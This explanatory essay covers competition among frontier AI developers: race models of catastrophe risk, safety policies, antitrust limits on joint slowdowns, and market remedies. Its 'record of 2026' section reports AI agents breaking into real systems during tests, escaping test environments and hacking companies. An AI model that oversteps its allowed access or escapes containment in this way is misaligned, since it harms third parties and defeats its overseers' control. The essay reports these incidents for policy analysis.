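Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk. Less hostility between teams lowers it. A larger μ also lowers it, because skimping on safety then makes up for less of a team's lack of capability. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability.

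Adding teams raises the risk except in the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a five-team race is less likely to be weak than the winner of a smaller one. This slightly outweighs the effect of the extra competition, so the risk falls from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can set its safety at 0.4, because the runner-up would have to drop every precaution to catch it. For a given lead, the number of rivals doesn't affect how much care the leader takes. Extra teams do harm only by shrinking the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams.

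### Are the assumptions realistic?

The model has a single race with a winner. Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors as well. If so, coming first is worth less than in the model. But a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will still skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If instead every developer's AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14 per cent with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and 40 per cent with ten. More developers would then add risk even if none of them hurried. The true increase is probably smaller, because developers use similar methods and may all succeed or fail together.

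*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the disaster in the model harms every team equally. The size of the disaster can then be irrelevant to a company's decision about whether to go first. Suppose a company gains 10 from releasing a powerful AI first and 2 from coming second, and a disaster that would cause it a loss of D has the same probability p whoever goes first. The company compares 10 − pD with 2 − pD, so it goes first however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model, where rivals race as if the danger did not exist.

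The argument fails if one company's restraint makes its rivals slow down too. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real companies watch each other for years and can respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop development permanently. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. The same argument applies to more than two companies. If they learn of each other's stopping too slowly, they may never stop, in which case a disaster eventually becomes certain. Knowing what rivals are doing can therefore reduce the risk, although knowing how capable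 they are increases it in the 2013 model.

In a later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the companies' top speed, and danger arises when AI gets ahead of it. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What happens depends on the level of danger:

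- below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace together
- between that level and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other
- above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, but holding back is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. More danger produces more restraint here, and a leader may even wait for its rival to catch up, if AI is not already too far ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies keep new models secret for longer, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

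### Does the risk still rise with more companies?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when there are more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, which raises both the pace of development and the risk of disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit it anyway.

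Below that number, giving each company more resources brings AGI sooner but can still lower the risk, because companies put some of the extra resources into safety. The type of competitor also matters. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the model suggests that a public project built for safety could lower the risk by encouraging private companies to be more careful, even though it would add another developer.

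Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger to be worthwhile, and the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each company takes account of only its own share of the danger, and the second because it has more rivals to beat. With three companies, the result is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3 per cent. (This measures accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of disaster when the danger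 is small.)

| Companies | Cut in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A single company has no rival to beat and bears all the danger it creates, so it moves at the pace that would be best for the whole industry. But the 75 per cent for three companies is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would race at the speed in that scenario. If the assumption is 25 per cent, racing raises the risk by 21 percentage points compared with the best common pace, rather than 69. The table is good evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

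### Leads, rivalry and open weights

In Gan's model, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the risk with three companies to 49 per cent, below the 53 per cent for two companies with the full advantage. Weakening the rivalry can therefore reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. The advantage of a head start would shrink if, for instance, customers could easily switch to a better model released later.

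A merger can also fail to give anyone more time. If the second and third companies in a race combine, the leader has fewer competitors but may face a stronger one closer behind. If the leader instead doubles its lead, it gains time even though the number of companies stays the same. There are few leading companies today, but they overtake one another within months, so they have little time to spare.

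Open-weight models shorten the time a cautious company can delay without losing its lead. If anyone can download a model three months behind the best, a leader that delays for six months will probably fall behind a freely available model. Anyone with enough chips can also develop such a model further, so counting only the leading companies may miss many developers whose work could go wrong.

Openness could also slow the race. If every company published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the 69-month pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and releasing a model's weights does not reveal how its makers trained it. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals and deliberate misuse.

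### The case for few

A company with a comfortable lead can delay a release to fix a problem without losing its place. It also has more profit to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies companies that build products on another firm's AI model, and finds that competition between them encourages spending on safety but cuts the profits that pay for it.

An agreement to slow down AI development is easier to keep with fewer companies. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three companies (0.9³) and 35 per cent with ten (0.9¹⁰). Such an agreement between competitors may not be lawful.

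Having fewer companies also makes inspection simpler and leaves fewer places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. But a thief needs only one copy, so three companies with poor security could be more dangerous than ten with good security.

### The case for many

If the world depended on one developer whose method of controlling AI turned out to be flawed, every important system might share the flaw, and nobody would have a tested alternative. With several developers, customers could switch to another model while the company with the flaw fixed its own.

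Competitors are also good critics. They employ people who understand the technology, and they gain when a rival's mistakes become public. A monopolist's own staff might see the same problems but have more to lose by exposing them.

Different companies may try different approaches to safety, which makes it more likely that at least one will work. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. Similar companies could therefore create the danger of a race without the benefit of variety. The paper also shows that competition can make companies wait too long, because each wants to learn from another's experiment before taking the risk itself.

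Companies may also compete on safety if customers want it and can recognise it. A bank can test whether an AI agent leaks its data, for example, but it can't easily test whether the developer's next model might escape human control. Its choice of supplier therefore puts much less pressure on developers to prevent a loss of control.

Finally, several companies with similar AI can limit what any one of them, or a government allied with it, can do with its power.

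### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies these arguments to a proposal to merge Western efforts to build AGI into one project close to the American government. Forethought's best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power too much. Forethought stresses that the answer is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident centralising would be good.

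A single Western project would remove most racing between Western companies, but regulation might also reduce it. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution near the end of the race. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project.

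Concentrating AI development in a single project could also make security better or worse. A single project would have more money and access to the government's best protection, but spies would try harder and start earlier. The project might also become so large that it had more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects together.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and it would have less reason to sell its best AI to others. Its designers could require it to share its models and accept outside checks, but it could abandon those rules once it was powerful enough. Companies in a competitive market, by contrast, have to sell good products to survive.

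Some readers replied that the analysis missed the greatest benefit of centralising, which is that it would probably slow progress a great deal. On Forethought's own reasoning, though, a slower American project would have a smaller lead over China and therefore less room for caution. Other readers argued that each extra project is another chance to build an AI with harmful goals, or asked how competently anyone would run a single project.

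Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and says a higher figure could make centralising worthwhile. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent could therefore accept all of the argument about power and still prefer one project.

A compromise would limit the central project to the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. Private companies would adapt the resulting models and compete to sell them. This would remove the race at the most dangerous stage and keep a choice of suppliers, but only if the central project stayed within its limits. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead considers a project run by several governments, which could make it harder for any one of them to take control. Forethought thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between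 one project and several.

### Can a careful leader raise standards?

Anthropic has long argued that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

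On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor described the change as dropping the pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no point in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) said that part of its original theory had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such plans. But tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

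The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It still aims to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

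Any of its competitors could reason the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic's record suggests that rivals copy safeguards when they aren't too burdensome. Anthropic introduced its current protections at what it calls reasonable cost, but it dropped its promise to pause, which could have made it lose its place at the frontier.

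Models differ on how rivals would respond if one company held back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly commits to slowing down, the others slow down too. In Gan's main example, one of three companies cuts its research to the safest pace, and the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

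The response also depends on the number of companies. When they start out level and one slows slightly, Gan finds that the others slow down only if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the value of winning the market and B is what each company is worth without it. If Π is three times B, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't respond, and three or more speed up. A good example may therefore work best when there are very few companies to follow it.

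Evidence on whether safety standards are rising is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in assessing risks. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. If Anthropic's example influenced the industry, it influenced some companies much more than others, and the index can't show why any of them changed.

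Some insiders think competition has weakened Anthropic's own standards. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February change, as The Next Web reported that month. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Even if the criticism is right, the industry would be safer without Anthropic only if the extra speed its competition adds outweighs its influence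 on other companies' safety, and nobody has measured either.

### The record of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, despite close competition. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

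These pauses count against the idea that no company can stop while its rivals continue. But the second lasted only 11 days, and one of the closest open-weight followers was then about two to three months behind the best models. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months and risk losing its place at the frontier. They also don't show what a company without rivals would have done. It could have paused for longer without being overtaken, but it might also have felt less pressure to reassure customers and the public.

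Several developers had similar accidents that year. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, including the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

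People who favour fewer companies can say that each extra developer brought another set of accidents. At least three companies failed to keep models inside their tests, and this similarity also weakens the argument that many developers bring varied methods. But outsiders could compare the companies' accounts, which would have been impossible with a single developer.

All these companies worked in the same market at the same time, so the accidents can't show how often a monopolist or a much larger group of developers would have had them. The number of published cases also depends on how hard each company looks and how much it discloses. Rivalry may have led companies to test carelessly, but powerful agents and badly configured tests could have caused the same break-ins at a company with no competitors.

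An auditor with access to developers' internal records could compare how long a company tests its models when a rival is about to release one with how long it tests them when it has a clear lead. If companies consistently cut tests short under pressure, that would be direct evidence that rivalry makes them less careful. It would not show how careful they would be if they had no rivals left.

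## May rival AI companies agree to slow down, and would that protect their position?

Rival AI companies that agreed to slow down could be breaking US law, even if they all feared a disaster. In September 2026, Anthropic asked the US government to permit rivals to discuss safety, and officials replied that the leading companies wanted protection from competition. A pause for everyone would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage, but a limit on the leaders alone would erode it.

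### From a proposed pause to a lawsuit

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI published on 4 June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but warned that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up.

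In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked at least two companies. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The petition had 1,134 signers at launch and 1,324 when Willison counted them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

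The petition carried little legal risk, because American competitors may lobby their government together. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three laws on frontier AI sent a letter urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement would carry more legal risk than the petition did.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind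 for several weeks, according to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, responded on 15 September. He said that companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

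Congress was divided. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together outside antitrust law. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

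Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By October, the administration was calling this request "moat-digging", a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors out. The exemption would be much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described in September. Companies could use that waiver to compare test results, while the exemption would let them decide together when customers get better products.

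### What the subscribers claim

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all American subscribers. They claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want the court to forbid the alleged agreement and award treble damages, or three times the loss. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million.

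The subscribers rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan points out that the subscribers do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger.

They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is a weak argument, since a careful company would ask for permission before making an agreement. Lehane's remark is more useful to them, but how useful depends on what the companies discussed in those weeks. If their engineers only compared ways of testing models, that would not be an agreement on how fast to build the next ones.

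The subscribers have to prove an agreement, because companies that slow down separately don't break any rule, even if each expects the others to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies because the customers had shown only that the companies behaved alike. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did more than behave alike, because they responded to a specific proposal. But Altman's promise to "pace the frontier" and Musk's post, "Dario is right", set no speed, limit or date.

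### Why safety is a difficult defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by allowing a product neither could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

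A few kinds of agreement, mainly those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts don't consider the companies' reasons for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because it is in form a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition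 itself was dangerous.

The case for an AI pause likewise rests on the claim that competition makes developers hurry and that hurried developers build dangerous models. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the argument for leniency depends mainly on the scale of the danger.

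Companies have a better defence for joint safety work that improves their products. If three developers design a common test for whether an agent leaks data, customers can compare products more easily, which helps competition without requiring anyone to delay a release.

The legal risk therefore depends on how the companies organise a pause. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. The table compares three versions of this scheme against a pause required by law.

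| Arrangement | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test stops another's work | Companies may leave or dispute the results |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High, because it resembles a limit on output | They may never dare to sign |
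| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Promises, inspections and penalties make a pause credible to the companies taking part, but a court would also use them as evidence that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

### What companies could do lawfully

A standard-setting body can write common tests and safety procedures without deciding when anyone may release a model, but its members can still misuse it. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote against plastic pipes, and they won 394 to 390. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to what they had done.

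Companies can also describe their plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable reply would reassure the companies about federal enforcement, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants this guidance to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

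A binding government order would protect the companies much more than a letter or official encouragement would. Altman has discussed slowing down with White House officials, but in 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not excuse oil companies' price-fixing. The state lawmakers' letter does not protect the companies either, because a state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law only by having a clear policy of its own and actively supervising the companies.

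Congress could solve the problem with an exemption that lets the companies agree on their own terms, or with a mandate that sets the terms in law and requires developers to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Amodei proposed something closer to a mandate in June, when he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Obeying a mandate would not be a conspiracy, although companies could still lobby for thresholds that suit them.

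An American exemption would not bind European authorities. The EU stopped approving individual agreements between competitors in 2004, so it has no equivalent waiver to grant. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that the EU's only informal safe harbour for competitors' joint standards covers sustainability.

### What antitrust experts prefer

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hardly any of them wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but that agency guidance would help, perhaps through prompt business review letters.

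The panellists had different reasons. One said developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance. Another thought a standard-setting body might be enough. A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and because other industries would then make the same argument for their own good causes. This expert still favoured guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can amend a law. At least one would accept either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber quotes the panellists anonymously, so readers can't check whether any of them advise AI companies.

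Other specialists also doubt that the companies need an exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they too want properly structured safety talks. Felstead is more sympathetic to the companies. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements and thinks the fear of years in court discourages useful cooperation, even where the companies might eventually win.

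### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A joint slowdown naturally invites suspicion because it could be profitable even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three companies each spend $8 billion a year on research, mainly to take customers from one another. If all three halved their spending, their market shares might stay the same and each would save $4 billion a year. A company that halved its spending alone would lose customers. Each company therefore wants the others to slow down too, whether its motive is safety or profit, so its wish to coordinate is weak evidence of either motive.

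An agreement's terms are more informative. In the next table, two leaders start with capabilities of 100 and 90, and a newcomer starts with 60. Each gains 5 points a month unless a rule stops it.

| Rule | First leader after six months | Second leader | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 130 | 120 | 90 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Only the two leaders stop | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
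| No new models above 80, but existing ones stay on sale | 100 | 90 | 80 |

If every AI company stops developing new models, the leaders keep their lead and go on selling the models they have. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, makes this point about Anthropic, whose revenue would continue during a pause. The leaders' models would also stop losing sales to newer ones, which now happens within months. A newcomer might run out of money before it had a model good enough to sell.

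If only the leaders stop, the newcomer cuts the first leader's advantage from 40 points to 10 within six months and could overtake it two months later. The newcomer also benefits if all companies agree not to exceed the leaders' current level of 100, because it reaches that level after eight months and then competes on equal terms. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn partly from the leaders' newest models.

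The last rule also protects the leaders, though less than a stop for everyone would. The newcomer reaches 80 after four months and then stays 20 points behind the first leader for as long as the rule lasts. A strict licence for new models above 80 could have a similar effect if the leaders already had licences. Safety rules that treat everyone alike can also favour large companies. Paperwork costing $50 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

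Anthropic's June proposal covered developers "at or near the frontier", so a distant newcomer could apparently keep advancing until it got close. The proposal resembles the common ceiling more than a stop for everyone. Amodei has said Anthropic supports policies that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, although he concedes AI tends to concentrate power (Fortune, 2026).

A long pause would also be financially risky for Anthropic, because it is counting on rapid growth to pay for the computing power it has reserved. It could use some of its research chips to serve more customers, but only if demand for its existing models grew.

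The charge of self-protection is stronger against another Anthropic policy. According to Willison, the company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would make it more expensive for other companies to follow the leaders, even if the leaders never slowed down. It might also make dangerous capabilities harder to copy, so the policy could serve both safety and Anthropic's profits.

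The best Chinese models are a few months behind the frontier, so a longer pause by American companies alone could put a Chinese company in front. Anthropic therefore wants companies in several countries to stop together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

### Terms that would separate a safety agreement from a cartel

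Regulators and courts can examine an agreement's terms for evidence of executives' motives. Five terms would help to show that an agreement is about safety, though companies could abuse each of them.

| Term | How it should work | How companies could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Independent evaluators check every member and publish what they find | The evaluators pass each member's plans to its rivals |
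| A trigger based on danger | A pause starts when a model fails a published test | Members choose a test that only newcomers are likely to fail |
| Expiry | The pause ends on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies another | Members renew it automatically |
| Open membership | Any developer may join on equal terms, and none has to | Members get suppliers to refuse chips to outsiders |
| Narrow scope | The agreement covers only the dangerous work | Members use safety meetings to discuss prices and release dates |

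None of these is enough alone. Cartels need verification too, because each member worries that the others are cheating. In the 1990s, an outside auditor, the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand, organised meetings and audited sales figures for a cartel of chemical companies and kept the cartel secret.

Amodei's proposal for evaluators avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's version gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Neither company has to delay a model to provide this access, so both could do it even if a court stopped them from agreeing on a common speed.

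## What would keep the market open, and when must it be done?

Governments can keep the AI market open without the leading companies' agreement. Some remedies, such as letting people take their chat history to a rival, cost so little that there is no good reason to wait. Others, such as making Google choose between its cloud business and its AI models, could do lasting damage if the market would have stayed open anyway. Governments can reasonably hold those back for now, but only if they decide in advance what would make them act.

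### Letting customers take their data with them

Until 1993, an American business that switched telephone companies lost its toll-free number, which might be painted on its vans. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices once businesses could keep their numbers.

A chatbot user's equivalent of the phone number is their past conversations and what the chatbot has learned from them. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most large chatbots let users download their conversations, and that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services. Claude accepts a summary of what another chatbot remembers. *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic offered this tool while a "QuitChatGPT" movement was sending it new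 users. Google followed in March with a tool that imports memories as well as chats (*Make the switch*, Google, 2026).

These import tools are voluntary, and a company has more reason to help customers join than leave. A law could require every chatbot to export its profile of a user in a format that other chatbots can read. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because the file may contain a family's medical worries and other people's secrets. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has built a tool to show that people can move such data safely.

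Businesses would gain more from a common interface that let their software use any developer's model, and from being able to leave cloud contracts more cheaply. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act is due to ban the fees that cloud companies charge customers who leave. Portability can also backfire, as in the openness trap, if developers stop offering low prices to customers they can't expect to keep.

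### Equal access

An equal-access rule makes a company that controls a route to customers serve its rivals on the same terms as its own products. After the AT&T break-up, local telephone companies had to connect callers to any long-distance carrier on equal terms, which helped end AT&T's dominance of long-distance calls. The Digital Markets Act applies the same idea to phones. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes extending it to cloud computing, to the models that developers sell access to, and to chips while they are scarce.

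The rule is expensive to enforce, because a regulator has to keep checking whether a rival's service is as fast and reliable. Rivals could report problems, but they may fear angering a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman also want cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which could help them avoid undercutting each other. When the Danish competition authority began publishing concrete makers' prices in 1993, those prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard's *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

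### Reviewing partnerships and capacity deals

Regulators can prevent some foreclosure by reviewing deals before they close. In February 2022, Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after the FTC sued. Arm stayed independent, but that didn't stop it from entering its customers' market. It now competes in data centre chips itself, and Bologa notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether it is exploiting its control of those designs.

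Many AI deals also fall outside merger law. In 2024, the UK's competition authority concluded that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. Governments could require companies to report large investments and computing contracts even when no one acquires control. The main drawback would be delay and lost funding. Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to OpenAI if reviews had deterred the cloud companies that backed it.

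### Public computing facilities

A public computing facility rents or gives chips to researchers and companies that can't afford long private contracts. Japan has one, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. It is useful for universities and small developers, but has only about 0.4 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The American plan for a National AI Research Resource left open whether the government would own the computers or rent them from the large cloud companies. Renting would give those companies more business.

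Narechania and Sitaraman themselves expect a public cloud to increase competition only marginally. Goldstein and Salib doubt it would do even that. They argue that chips and engineers are scarcer than money, and that a public project would have to compete with everyone else for both. At the time, Meta was rumoured to be offering engineers packages of $100 million. They would support a state laboratory only if it pursued a goal companies were likely to neglect.

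### Separating clouds from models

Separation forbids a company to own two successive stages of production, which removes its reason to favour itself. It is easier to enforce than equal access, because a company either owns the forbidden business or doesn't. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, to keep them from favouring their own coal over competitors'. But in 1909 the Supreme Court let a railway carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, which left a large gap in the rule.

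A rule for AI could have the same gap. If Amazon had to give up its own models but could keep its shares in Anthropic, it would still profit from favouring that developer. If it had to sell the shares too, developers would lose an important source of money.

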